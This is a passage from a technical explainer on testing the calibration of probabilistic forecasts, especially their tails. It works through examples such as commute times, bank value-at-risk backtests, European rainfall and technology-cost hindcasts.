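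The result can also depend on a single outcome. Under an ordinary weekday forecast, a 45-minute drive has a score of 3 and a 60-minute drive has a score of 6. The log-likelihood uses the squared scores, so the longer drive counts about four times as heavily against the forecast. This is reasonable if the drive really took an hour, but a drive recorded as an hour by mistake would count just as heavily.

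### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and folded PIT values

Another way to avoid choosing a cut-off is to use all of them. Let Fₙ(u) be the share of PIT values at or below u. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between this share and its expected value,

D = max |Fₙ(u) − u|, over all u between 0 and 1.

Valentin presents the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as the limit of testing coverage at more and more levels while allowing for the overlap between them. A single critical value, about 1.36/√n for a 5% test, applies to every level, so no Bonferroni correction is needed.

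That critical value is far too large for the tails. Fₙ(u) varies most by chance near the median, where its standard deviation is 0.5/√n, and much less near 0 or 1, but the test uses the same critical gap everywhere. With 40 drives the critical gap is 0.21, so at least 13 drives must exceed the 90% cut-off to cause a rejection there, compared with nine for the exact binomial test. With 1,000 outcomes, the 1% tail would have to hold 53 instead of the expected ten, and an empty 1% tail could not cause a rejection because it makes a gap of only 0.01.

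Applying the test to the folded values V = |2U − 1|, which are also uniform if the forecast is correct, makes it more sensitive to a wrong width. Suppose a normal forecast has 0.75 times the true standard deviation. The largest expected gap between the distribution of its PIT values and the uniform distribution is 0.069, which equals the critical value at about 385 outcomes. Folding adds the equal gaps from the two sides, so the largest gap becomes 0.138 and reaches the critical value at about 96 outcomes.

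The same addition makes the two tails indistinguishable, because the folded values contain only the sum of the two tail counts. If the PIT values have density h(u), V is uniform whenever h(u) + h(1 − u) = 2 for every u. The density h(u) = 2u satisfies this condition but puts 1% of outcomes in the lower 10% tail and 19% in the upper one, much like the counts of one and eight in the main example. A test of the folded values would reject it no more often than a correct forecast. The unfolded values have an expected gap of 0.25 at the median, which 40 outcomes would usually reveal.

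### Weighted tests

A tester may care about some parts of the tail more than others. Gordy and McNeil turn this preference into a test by assigning a weight to every cut-off. Each outcome's score W is the total weight of the cut-offs it exceeds. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of W under a correct forecast, and W̄ is the average score of n outcomes, the test statistic is

Z = √n (W̄ − μ)/σ,

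which is approximately standard normal. Putting all the weight on one cut-off gives the ordinary score test of a tail count.

Suppose the commuter spreads the weight evenly between 0.90 and 1. A drive scores 0 if its PIT value U is below 0.90, and (U − 0.90)/0.10 otherwise. If the forecasts are calibrated, one drive in ten has a positive score on average, and these positive scores average one half, so μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.176. The expected total for 40 drives is 2.0. If each late drive lies in the middle of its bin, the total is 4.0 in version A and 5.5 in version B. Z is then 1.80 for version A and 3.15 for version B, whereas the score test of the count gives 2.11 for both.

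A test with a single set of weights can miss a forecast whose errors change sign within the tail. If moderate losses are rarer than forecast and extreme ones more common, the average score may be almost right. This happened in simulations that used a normal forecast for 750 Student t outcomes. Widening the weighted range from 98.5–99.5% to 95–99.5% lowered the power of most single-weight tests, because the wider range included the point where losses went from too rare to too common. To address this, Gordy and McNeil score every outcome twice, once with weights that increase towards the extreme end and once with weights that decrease, and test both averages together with two degrees of freedom.

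They applied the tests to PIT values that US banks had reported for ten equity and currency portfolios in 2014–2016, about 750 trading days each. They found three models wrong at the 1% level with every set of weights, in both the narrow and the wide range. Two of these models had too many large losses. The third was so cautious that only two days had PIT values above 0.95, against 37 expected. One model passed every test. For the other six portfolios, the result depended on the weights:

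| PIT value | Nominal share | Portfolio 104 | Portfolio 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.985 | 3.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.985 to 0.995 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Above 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| p-value, equal weights, narrow range | | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| p-value, equal weights, wide range | | 0.0004 | 0.84 |
| p-value, two sets of weights, wide range | | 0.007 or less | 0.003 |

Portfolio 104 had the right share of days above 0.995 but too few moderately large losses, so only the test over the wide range detected the fault. Portfolio 108 had too few moderate losses and too many extreme ones. With equal weights over the wide range, these two errors almost cancelled, but the test with two sets of weights detected them. A test based on a plain count of losses beyond the 95% quantile would not have rejected the model, since there were 30 such days against 37 expected.

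Gordy and McNeil decline to name a best set of weights. Weighting the extreme end most heavily often gives the most power, but one or two very large PIT values can then determine the result. Such values can be errors. In a few cases, a bank reported a PIT value of 1 for a loss smaller than its own value at risk. As with cut-offs, the tester has to choose the weights before seeing the data.

### Tail calibration: how often and how far

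The tests so far set the cut-off at a fixed quantile of each forecast, so a 21-minute drive on a quiet Sunday can count as extreme. People who plan for floods or storms care about a fixed threshold in the outcome's own units. Allen and colleagues propose checking two things above a high threshold t.

The occurrence ratio compares the number of outcomes above t with the number the forecasts implied:

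(number of outcomes above t)/Σ(1 − Fᵢ(t)).

It should be close to 1, and a higher value means that the forecasts understated the danger. The severity check uses only the outcomes above t and computes an excess PIT value for each:

(F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)).

The excess PIT value of an outcome y above a threshold t is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome no higher than y, given that it exceeded t. For an ordinary weekday and a threshold of 40 minutes, a 45-minute drive has an excess PIT value of 0.94. These values should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated if, as t approaches the highest possible outcome, their distribution approaches uniform and the ratio of the observed to the predicted frequency of outcomes above t approaches one.

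A forecast can pass the occurrence check and fail the severity check. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, each outcome follows an exponential distribution with a rate that varies randomly between cases. The forecasts are also exponential, with rates drawn independently from the same source. The average forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is then correct, so the expected occurrence ratio is 1. But very large outcomes mostly come from cases with a low rate, and the forecasts for those cases are no wider than usual. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, only about 14% of excess PIT values fall below 0.5 at the threshold that one outcome in 1,000 exceeds.

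The reverse failure can also happen. If a forecast's probability of exceeding each level from 40 minutes up is exactly half the true probability, the factor of one half cancels in the excess PIT values, so they are uniform, but the occurrence ratio is 2.

Uniform PIT values do not guarantee tail calibration either. Suppose outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1, and a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between a uniform forecast from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The first forecast gives PIT values spread evenly over the upper half of their range, and the second does the same over the lower half. The combined PIT values are therefore uniform, and every tail bin contains the expected share. But 10% of outcomes exceed 0.9, while the two forecasts give this event probabilities of 5% and 55%, an average of 30%. The occurrence ratio is 0.33, and it falls towards zero as the threshold approaches 1.

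Checking tail calibration takes a lot of data. With 100 outcomes above the threshold, chance typically moves the occurrence ratio by about 10%, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the excess PIT values cannot detect a gap smaller than 0.14. If 1% of outcomes exceed the threshold, getting 100 of them takes about 10,000 forecasts.

### Rainfall forecasts in Europe

Allen and colleagues had enough data to try this on one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They compared 81,548 forecasts with measurements, using thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier rainfall.

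The raw forecasts came from a 51-member ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They were too narrow and too high overall, and their tail calibration worsened as the threshold rose. Replacing each ensemble with a smooth logistic distribution of the same mean and standard deviation improved the tails but made overall calibration worse.

The other two methods corrected the ensemble statistically, using 20 years of past forecasts. One assumed a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Both produced much better PIT histograms than the raw ensemble, but the logistic version's tails were too light. At 10 and 15 mm, tests of both occurrence and severity rejected every method except the GEV version, with p-values of practically zero. The GEV version had these p-values:

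| Threshold | Occurrence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The severity results do not show that the GEV forecasts became more accurate further into the tail, because the test had much less power at the highest threshold. About 2,400 measurements exceeded 5 mm, but only about 400 exceeded 15 mm. The p-values also assume independent outcomes, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day.

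### Why scoring rules cannot settle tail behaviour

The logistic forecasts scored about 1% *better* than the GEV forecasts on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the usual penalty for weather forecasts. Allen and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that explains how this can happen. For any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules together does not solve the problem.

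The CRPS shows why. If G is the true distribution, issuing F instead raises the expected score by

∫ (F(y) − G(y))² dy.

Suppose ordinary weekday drives follow a normal distribution with mean 30 minutes and standard deviation 5. A forecast matches this distribution up to the 99.9% quantile but has a much heavier tail beyond it, where the probability of exceeding a given delay beyond 30 minutes is inversely proportional to the cube of the delay. The forecast gives a drive of over an hour a probability of about one in 7,300, while the true probability is about one in a billion. Yet the two distribution functions never differ by more than 0.001, and the increase in the expected score depends on the square of that difference, so the score rises from 2.82 minutes by less than 0.00001.

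The rule is still proper because the true distribution has the best expected score. But the difference between its score and a wrong distribution's can be too small to detect in any realistic test set. Scores that give extra weight to high outcomes have the same limitation.

### Training models for tail calibration

Forecasters often fit their models by minimising such a score, so the fitted models can also have poorly calibrated tails. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tests this on forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations. It compares a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a truncated normal distribution, and a generative neural network that produces 250 sample values. All three had tail-calibration problems when trained on the CRPS alone.

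The researchers trained each neural model 100 times from different random starting points. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their calibration above the threshold of 12.5 metres per second varied widely with the starting point.

They then tried adding three different penalties to the CRPS during training. A penalty on overall miscalibration made tail calibration worse in two of the three models. The other two penalties were aimed at the tail. One was a second CRPS that counted only the part of the distribution above the threshold. The other measured tail miscalibration directly, as

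∫ |O · q(u) − u| du, for u from 0 to 1,

where O is the occurrence ratio and q(u) is the u-quantile of the excess PIT values. The table shows how each of the two tail penalties changed the results on later data, with the same penalty multiplier of 5 throughout. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Penalty | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical | Tail miscalibration | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
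| | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail miscalibration | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

The weighted CRPS offered the better trade-off at this setting. It improved tail calibration by almost half in all three models with very little loss elsewhere, although a proper score cannot guarantee a correct tail. The direct penalty improved the tail more in two of the models but made their overall calibration worse. In the simple model, overall calibration worsened by 187%. That percentage is large because the model was well calibrated overall to begin with, and in absolute terms its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened.

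About 2.5% of the wind speeds in the training data exceeded the threshold, and many of those winds would have done little damage. The researchers would have preferred a higher threshold, but too few observations would have exceeded it.

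## Outcomes that move together and errors that cancel

The binomial tests so far assume that each outcome falls in a tail independently of the others. One-step-ahead forecasts that use all past outcomes satisfy this assumption if they are correct. If the commuter instead writes down all 40 forecasts in advance, each can be the right distribution given what the commuter knows at the time, but the outcomes can still be dependent because unexpected roadworks can lengthen many of the drives at once.

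### How a shared shock widens the count

Let each outcome have an indicator that is 1 if it falls in the tail and 0 otherwise. Each indicator has variance p(1 − p). If the average correlation between two indicators is ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p) on average to the variance of the tail count X, so

Var(X) = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The expected count is still np. For 40 drives, a 10% tail and ρ = 0.05, the last factor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is 2.95, so the variance rises from 3.6 to 10.6.

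| | Independent drives | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the upper-tail count | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Score test p-value for eight late drives | 0.035 | 0.22 |
| Chance of eight or more late drives | 4.2% | 14% |
| Chance of an empty upper tail | 1.5% | 10% |
| p-value for the imbalance between one and eight | 0.013 | 0.23 |

The two chances in the right-hand column are based on a tail share that varies between test sets according to a beta distribution. The last row is based on normal errors with one shared component, which shifts all the drives in the same direction and so puts more of them in one tail and fewer in the other. A shared shock therefore does the most damage to the comparison between the two tails, which gave the strongest evidence against the commuter's forecast.

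If the errors are normal, a shared component that accounts for only 13% of their variance gives the indicators a correlation of 0.05. Estimation error shared by all the test outcomes has the same effect, and in the earlier example with ten training drives it produces a ρ of about 0.07.

The effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), is the number of independent outcomes that would estimate the tail share equally well. Here it is 13.6. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.05, the effective size can't exceed 1/ρ = 20, however many outcomes there are. Correlations too small to notice in any one pair add up over hundreds of pairs, so a tester should check Valentin's claim that dependence over time is typically weak enough for tests of uniformity to remain valid in sequential settings, though it may be true of his examples.

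### Overlapping forecast windows

Dependence also arises when forecasts cover overlapping periods. Suppose that every morning the commuter forecasts the average drive time over the next five working days. Consecutive windows share four of their five days. If the daily drive times are independent, the averages for windows that start one, two, three and four working days apart have correlations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the averages are also normal, the indicators for a 10% tail have correlations of 0.51, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.08. Over 40 windows, the variance of the tail count is 3.1 times the binomial variance, much as in the table above.

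Marzban, Wang and colleagues show in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms* that correlation over time can make a rank histogram misleading, although it contributes only to the histogram's sampling variability. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) addresses the same problem for formal tests of weather ensembles.

There are three main remedies:

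- **Use windows that do not overlap.** The binomial test then applies, provided that the daily drives are independent. But the 40 windows span only 44 days, which hold eight separate windows. A correct forecast leaves a 10% tail empty 43% of the time, and a one-sided 5% test for a surplus needs three of the eight in the tail.
- **Resample blocks.** The tester cuts the series of tail indicators into blocks longer than the dependence lasts, draws blocks at random with replacement until the series is as long as the original, and counts the tail outcomes. Repeating this many times gives a standard deviation to use in place of the binomial one. It keeps all the data, but 40 outcomes make only four separate blocks of ten, too few for a reliable estimate.
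- **Simulate the whole check.** The tester draws 44 daily drives from the forecaster's model, forms the 40 overlapping averages, counts the tail outcomes and repeats. The observed count can then be ranked among the simulated ones. Researchers have checked forecasts of technological progress this way.

Simulation is the best choice for a small test set, but it needs a model of how the outcomes move together, which forty separate predictive distributions do not provide. For the overlapping windows, the dependence follows from how the windows are built, but for the roadworks the analyst must assume a value of ρ, so it is worth reporting the p-value for several values of ρ.

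The overlapping windows have an effective sample size of about 13, compared with eight for separate windows, so using only separate windows is simpler but discards information.

For whole distributions, Taylor (2020), in *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration*, describes a test by Clements that allows for dependence. It fits this regression to the normal scores z:

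zₜ = c + ρzₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ρ is now the correlation between consecutive scores. The test requires c = 0 and an error variance of 1 − ρ². The scores then have mean 0 and variance 1, as they should, whatever ρ is.

### Christoffersen's tests

With one-step-ahead forecasts, dependence is itself a fault in the forecasts. If a late drive makes another more likely the next day, the commuter should have widened or raised the next forecast. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) wanted to test forecasts conditionally because much of the earlier literature had assumed constant variance even where that was clearly false.

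His independence test counts transitions. Let n₀₁ be the number of times a drive in the upper tail follows one outside it, n₁₁ the number of times one late drive follows another, and so on. The estimated chance of a late drive is π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) after a drive that was not late, and π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) after one that was. Under independence both equal a single share π, estimated by (n₀₁ + n₁₁)/(n₀₀ + n₀₁ + n₁₀ + n₁₁). The statistic compares the two likelihoods:

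LR_ind = 2 ln[(1 − π₀₁)^n₀₀ · π₀₁^n₀₁ · (1 − π₁₁)^n₁₀ · π₁₁^n₁₁] − 2 ln[(1 − π)^(n₀₀ + n₁₀) · π^(n₀₁ + n₁₁)].

If the misses are independent, Christoffersen's independence statistic LR_ind approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Adding Kupiec's statistic for the total number of misses gives the conditional coverage statistic LR_cc, with two degrees of freedom. It tests whether the probability of a miss equals the nominal share both after a non-miss (π₀₁) and after a miss (π₁₁).

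The table shows the results of both tests for two possible orderings of the 40 drives. The eight late drives form six separate runs in the first ordering and only three in the second. Neither ordering starts or ends with a late drive.

| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| n₀₀ (not late, then not late) | 25 | 28 |
| n₀₁ (not late, then late) | 6 | 3 |
| n₁₀ (late, then not late) | 6 | 3 |
| n₁₁ (late, then late) | 2 | 5 |
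| Share late after a drive that was not late | 19% | 10% |
| Share late after a late drive | 25% | 62.5% |
| LR_ind | 0.12 (p = 0.73) | 9.28 (p = 0.002) |
| LR_cc | 3.91 (p = 0.14) | 13.08 (p = 0.001) |

There are 39 transitions because the first drive has no predecessor. Dropping that drive raises Kupiec's statistic from 3.55 to 3.79 in both columns. The chi-squared approximation does well for the clustered series. If eight late drives fell on random days, they would form three or fewer runs only 0.15% of the time.

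Clustered misses count against a forecast only if the forecaster could have reacted to the previous outcome. If the forecast windows overlap, or each forecast was made before the previous outcome was known, misses can cluster even when the forecasts are correct.

The test compares each outcome only with the one before it. Suppose the 40 drives cover eight working weeks and the late drives are the eight Mondays. The next late drive is easy to predict, but no late drive directly follows another, and LR_ind is 3.59 (p = 0.058), so the test does not reject independence at the 5% level. Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, also warn that the test has limited power against general forms of clustering. They add that independent misses can still cluster if their probability is low in one period and high in another.

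Gordy and McNeil explain why looking at PIT values in order can also miss the problem. If a bank's model ignores changes in volatility, large losses and large gains alternate during turbulent periods, so the PIT values jump between near 0 and near 1 and tend to be uncorrelated. The folded values |2U − 1|, where U is the PIT value, stay high, and their autocorrelation reveals the fault.

### A comparison on bank trading desks

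*Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2007) compared eight tests using data from four trading desks at one large bank. Each desk had more than 600 days of profits and losses, with a 1% value at risk for each day. The bank used historical simulation, which reacts slowly when volatility changes.

They fitted a model with changing volatility to each desk's results, simulated new data from it, and applied historical simulation with a 250-day window to those data. They therefore ran every test on forecasts with a known, realistic fault. They also simulated the p-values, because the usual large-sample critical values were very inaccurate for a 1% tail.

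The best test overall was the Caviar test, which Berkowitz and colleagues adapted from work by Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli. It fits a logistic regression that predicts exceptions from the previous day's outcome and the value at risk. If the forecast is correct, neither should help predict exceptions. For 1% tails, the test had the most power for all four desks at every sample size, and for one desk it was the only test with good power. For 5% tails, a test based on the number of days between exceptions sometimes did better in larger samples. A test of autocorrelation over five days beat both its one-day version and Christoffersen's test, because the clusters of exceptions lasted longer than a day.

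These comparisons leave out simulated series with too few exceptions to compute a test, which matters mainly for 1% tails and 250-day samples. On the bank's actual forecasts, none of the eight tests rejected those of the first two desks. Four rejected the third desk's forecasts, which had one exception when more than six were expected, and two rejected the fourth's. When Berkowitz and colleagues added the other desks' values at risk to the Caviar regression, the Caviar test also rejected the second desk's forecasts.

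### Correct totals from wrong forecasts

Dependence can make a good forecast look bad by chance, but errors that cancel can make a bad forecast look good however much data there is. Suppose the commuter always forecasts a standard deviation of 5 minutes, while the true figure is 3.7 in summer and 6.4 in winter. Then 4.2% of drives fall in each 10% tail in summer and 15.8% in winter. If there are equally many drives in each season, the average is 10.0%.

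A second cut-off helps here, because errors in spread that cancel at one level rarely cancel at others. Each 1% tail would receive 1.8% of drives. But some errors cancel at every level. Gneiting and colleagues give the example of an "unfocused" forecaster, who faces the same simulated weather as their ideal forecaster. The outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. The unfocused forecaster tosses a coin to set τ to 1 or −1, then issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), so the forecast is centred half a unit too high or too low.

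| | Lower 10% tail | Centre | Upper 10% tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast too high (τ = 1) | 17.4% | 80.0% | 2.6% |
| Forecast too low (τ = −1) | 2.6% | 80.0% | 17.4% |
| All forecasts | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |

To see why the cancellation is exact, set μ to 0 and let y be the u-quantile of the forecast that is too high, so that

½[Φ(y) + Φ(y − 1)] = u.

The forecast that is too low has distribution function ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)]. At x = y − 1 this equals ½[Φ(y − 1) + Φ(y)] = u, so its u-quantile is y − 1. Outcomes fall below the two quantiles with probabilities Φ(y) and Φ(y − 1), which average u. This holds for every u, so the PIT values are uniform. They are also independent if the outcomes are, so testing for serial dependence does not reveal the errors either. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that unreliable weather ensembles can also produce a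 flat histogram.

The unfocused forecaster is not auto-calibrated. Allen and colleagues call a forecaster auto-calibrated if, whenever it issues a distribution F, the outcomes that follow have the distribution F. Auto-calibration implies uniform PIT values, but the converse does not hold.

### Five US banks before and during the financial crisis

Errors cancelled over time at five large US banks. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O’Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examines the banks' daily 1% values at risk from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, the exception rate differed significantly from 1% at only one bank. But almost all the exceptions came after May 2007, and tests rejected independence for every bank. The last column gives the exception rate for a simple benchmark that used a GARCH model to forecast volatility from each bank's past results.

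| Bank | Exceptions before June 2007 | Exceptions in the crisis | Benchmark in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

For example, if the exception rate is 0.1% over 1,200 calm days and 4% over 400 crisis days, the overall rate is 1.1%. A supervisor who looked only at the overall rate would approve forecasts that were wrong in both periods.

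The banks' early forecasts seemed too cautious partly because reported profits included fees and interest, which made losses rarer, while the values at risk covered only changes in the value of the banks' positions. In the crisis, the forecasts failed mostly because they adjusted slowly. The banks based them on one to five years of market history, so value at risk varied mostly over periods longer than a quarter, whereas profits and losses varied mainly within a quarter. The benchmark also had too many exceptions in the crisis, but at four of the five banks they did not cluster significantly.

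Bank 2 is an example of changing probabilities. Its exceptions during the crisis passed the independence test (p = 0.63) because they were frequent throughout that period.

O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended the study in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*. According to Gordy and McNeil's summary, tests rejected all five banks' forecasts as too cautious before the crisis (2001–2006), not cautious enough during it (2007–2009), and too cautious again afterward (2010–2014).

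### Checking within groups

The natural remedy is to count tail outcomes separately in groups of forecasts. Valentin recommends grouping by predicted spread, with equal numbers in each group. For safety, he considers the worst failure to be a model that is overconfident when it reports low uncertainty and too cautious when it reports high uncertainty. Random errors in a forecaster's estimates of the spread easily produce this pattern, because the lowest estimates will tend to be the ones that are too low.

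Splitting the outcomes into groups leaves a smaller sample in each. Valentin gives three to ten groups as typical. With 40 drives in four equal groups, each 10% tail would have an expected count of one. With five groups, a Bonferroni correction tests each at 1% to keep the overall level at 5%. Detecting a doubled share in a 10% tail with 80% power then takes about 107 outcomes per group, or 535 in all, instead of the 70 per group needed without the correction. The correction is only slightly conservative here because the groups share no outcomes.

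The groups must depend only on information available when the forecaster issued the forecast. Grouping by outcome makes even a correct forecast look wrong. For example, if one group contains the ordinary weekday drives that took over 40 minutes, every drive in it is above the forecast's 90% quantile.

The choice of group also determines which faults a test can detect. Strähl and Ziegel (2017) prove in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that the unfocused forecaster's PIT values remain uniform whatever the ideal, climatological and sign-reversed forecasters predict. Grouping by the true state of the weather, μ, would therefore not reveal the unfocused forecaster's fault. Grouping by predicted spread would not help either, since all the unfocused forecasts have the same spread.

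Grouping forecasts by their own centre works, because a forecast centred above zero has a 69% probability of being one of those that are too high. In that group, 12.8% of outcomes fall in the lower 10% tail and 7.2% in the upper 10% tail. The lower-tail surplus is small, so detecting it with 80% power would take about 750 forecasts in the group.

### Forecasts designed to pass

A forecaster who knows how the test works can make errors cancel on purpose. If four of the commuter's first 30 drives were late, extremely wide forecasts for the last ten would keep the total at four.

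Engle and Manganelli showed that worthless forecasts can also pass Christoffersen's tests. To fake a 10% quantile, a forecaster picks 10% of days at random and states a value so high that the outcome must fall below it, and on the other days states one so low that the outcome cannot. The misses are then independent and have the right frequency.

Taylor extends the trick to whole distributions. Each day the forecaster draws a random number u between 0 and 1, puts probability u on an impossibly low outcome and gives the rest to an impossibly high one. For example, the forecast for tomorrow's drive could give a 30% chance of zero minutes and a 70% chance of 24 hours. However long the drive takes, the PIT value is u, here 0.30. Over many days the PIT values are therefore uniform and independent, so they pass every test that uses only PIT values. A forecaster with a good point forecast can also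 choose the two impossible values so that the distribution has the right mean.

Anyone who looked at such a forecast would reject it, and it would do badly on a proper score. Taylor is concerned with forecasting competitions and other settings where nobody inspects each forecast, and with forecasters who use the trick only some of the time. He proposes adding the forecast's median as a predictor in the regression of normal scores and testing whether its coefficient is zero. When u is above one half, the median is the impossibly low value and the PIT value is high, so the two are strongly related. The mean would not work as the predictor, because the forecaster can control it. Taylor does not rule out that another strategy could defeat the new test.

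## What published coverage checks have found

Many published checks report how many outcomes fell inside an interval but not how many fell above it and how many below. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested forecasts of technology costs, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the method. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) and *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested intervals stated by language models. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) checked forecasts of hospital admissions for influenza.

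| Study | Test set | Assumed family | Separates the tails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond | 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies | Lognormal costs, so Student t errors | In plots |
| Lafond and colleagues | Forecasts for 51 technologies | The same | In plots of PIT values |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 1,000 questions | None | No |
| Epstein and colleagues | 500 questions | None | No |
| Frutos and colleagues | 52 to 86 national forecasts a season, plus states | None | No |

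### Technology costs

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the yearly shocks nₜ are independent and normal with standard deviation K. Both μ and K differ between technologies. For transistors, μ was −0.50, a fall of about 39% a year, and K was 0.24. For milk in the US, μ was −0.02 and K was 0.02.

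They tested the model by hindcasting. They estimated μ and K from the m yearly changes leading up to a past date, then forecast the cost in each later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. They used m = 5 because many of the series cover fewer than 20 years, and a short training window leaves more years to forecast.

A forecast τ years ahead adds τ times the estimated drift to the current log cost. Its error has two sources. The τ new shocks contribute a variance of τK², and the error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year, contributes τ²K²/m. The total variance is K²A, where A = τ + τ²/m. Dividing the error by √A and the estimated standard deviation K̂ gives the rescaled error

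ε = (actual log cost − forecast log cost)/(K̂√A).

This has a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, for the same reason the forecasts derived earlier do. The distribution doesn't depend on the technology or the horizon, so a one-year forecast for transistors can be pooled with a ten-year forecast for milk.

With m = 5, error in the estimated drift accounts for 80% of the variance at 20 years. A forecaster who ignored estimation error and used normal quantiles would find 15% of outcomes in each nominal 10% tail one year ahead and 30% twenty years ahead, even if the random walk were exactly right.

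The mean square of the actual errors was about twice what this model predicts. If every error were √2 times too large, each nominal 10% tail would hold 17% of outcomes. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good year for a technology tends to be followed by another. They replaced the shock nₜ with vₜ + θvₜ₋₁, where the v's are independent, and found that θ = 0.63 reproduced the size of the errors.

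They chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. Estimating θ from the cost series gave an average of only 0.25. But the shape of the error distribution and its growth over 20 horizons were also consistent with the model, which the choice of θ did not guarantee.

### Surrogate data for dependent hindcasts

The 6,391 forecasts contain far fewer than 6,391 independent outcomes. Neighbouring forecasts share training years and future shocks, and long series dominate the pool. The 79-year milk series alone supplies 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total, although Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results much. Because of this dependence, they simulated the whole check, using what they call surrogate data:

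1. For each technology, simulate a cost series as long as the real one, using its estimated drift and volatility and a chosen θ.
2. Make the same hindcasts from the simulated series and pool the rescaled errors.
3. Measure the distance between their distribution and the Student t distribution.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and find the share of simulated distances larger than the real one. This share is the p-value.

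They measured distance in three ways:

| θ | Sum of absolute gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The test rejected independent shocks (θ = 0) even more strongly. With autocorrelated shocks and only five training changes, the Student t distribution approximates the errors poorly, but the p-values are still usable because the simulated errors differ from it in the same way.

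The simulation treats technologies as independent, which they may not be. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a single 1972 book, and a rise in oil prices could make many chemicals more expensive at once. Allowing for such shared shocks would raise the p-values, so the rejection of θ = 0.25 is less certain than it looks.

The plots show positive and negative errors separately, where a positive error means the technology cost more than forecast. At long horizons the errors tended to be positive. This bias was not significant at the 10% level for horizons up to 11 years. There was evidence of bias at longer horizons, but it came from fewer technologies. The distances in the table combine both tails and all horizons, so a p-value of 0.2 does not rule out that more outcomes than expected fell in the upper tail of the long-range forecasts.

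The choice of technologies may also have hidden part of that surplus. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop, and those are the ones most likely to end up costing more than forecast.

The upper tail matters for their forecast that solar panels had about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With θ = 0, their formula would have given 1.3%. Checking the 5% figure would require the upper-tail count for forecasts about 17 years ahead, where the errors tended to be upward.

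### The extension to experience curves

Lafond and colleagues forecast costs from production instead of time. An experience curve assumes that a product's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. They regressed yearly changes in log cost on yearly changes in log cumulative production, again usually with five changes per forecast. If X stands for the changes in log cumulative production and σ² is the variance of the yearly shocks, the forecast error has variance

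σ²[τ + (sum of future X)²/(sum of past X²)].

If production grows at a constant rate, the expression in brackets equals A. Cumulative production grew quite smoothly for most of the products, so the two methods made similar errors. Experience curves were only slightly more accurate, even though the researchers used actual future production in the experience-curve forecasts. A forecaster who also had to predict production would need wider intervals.

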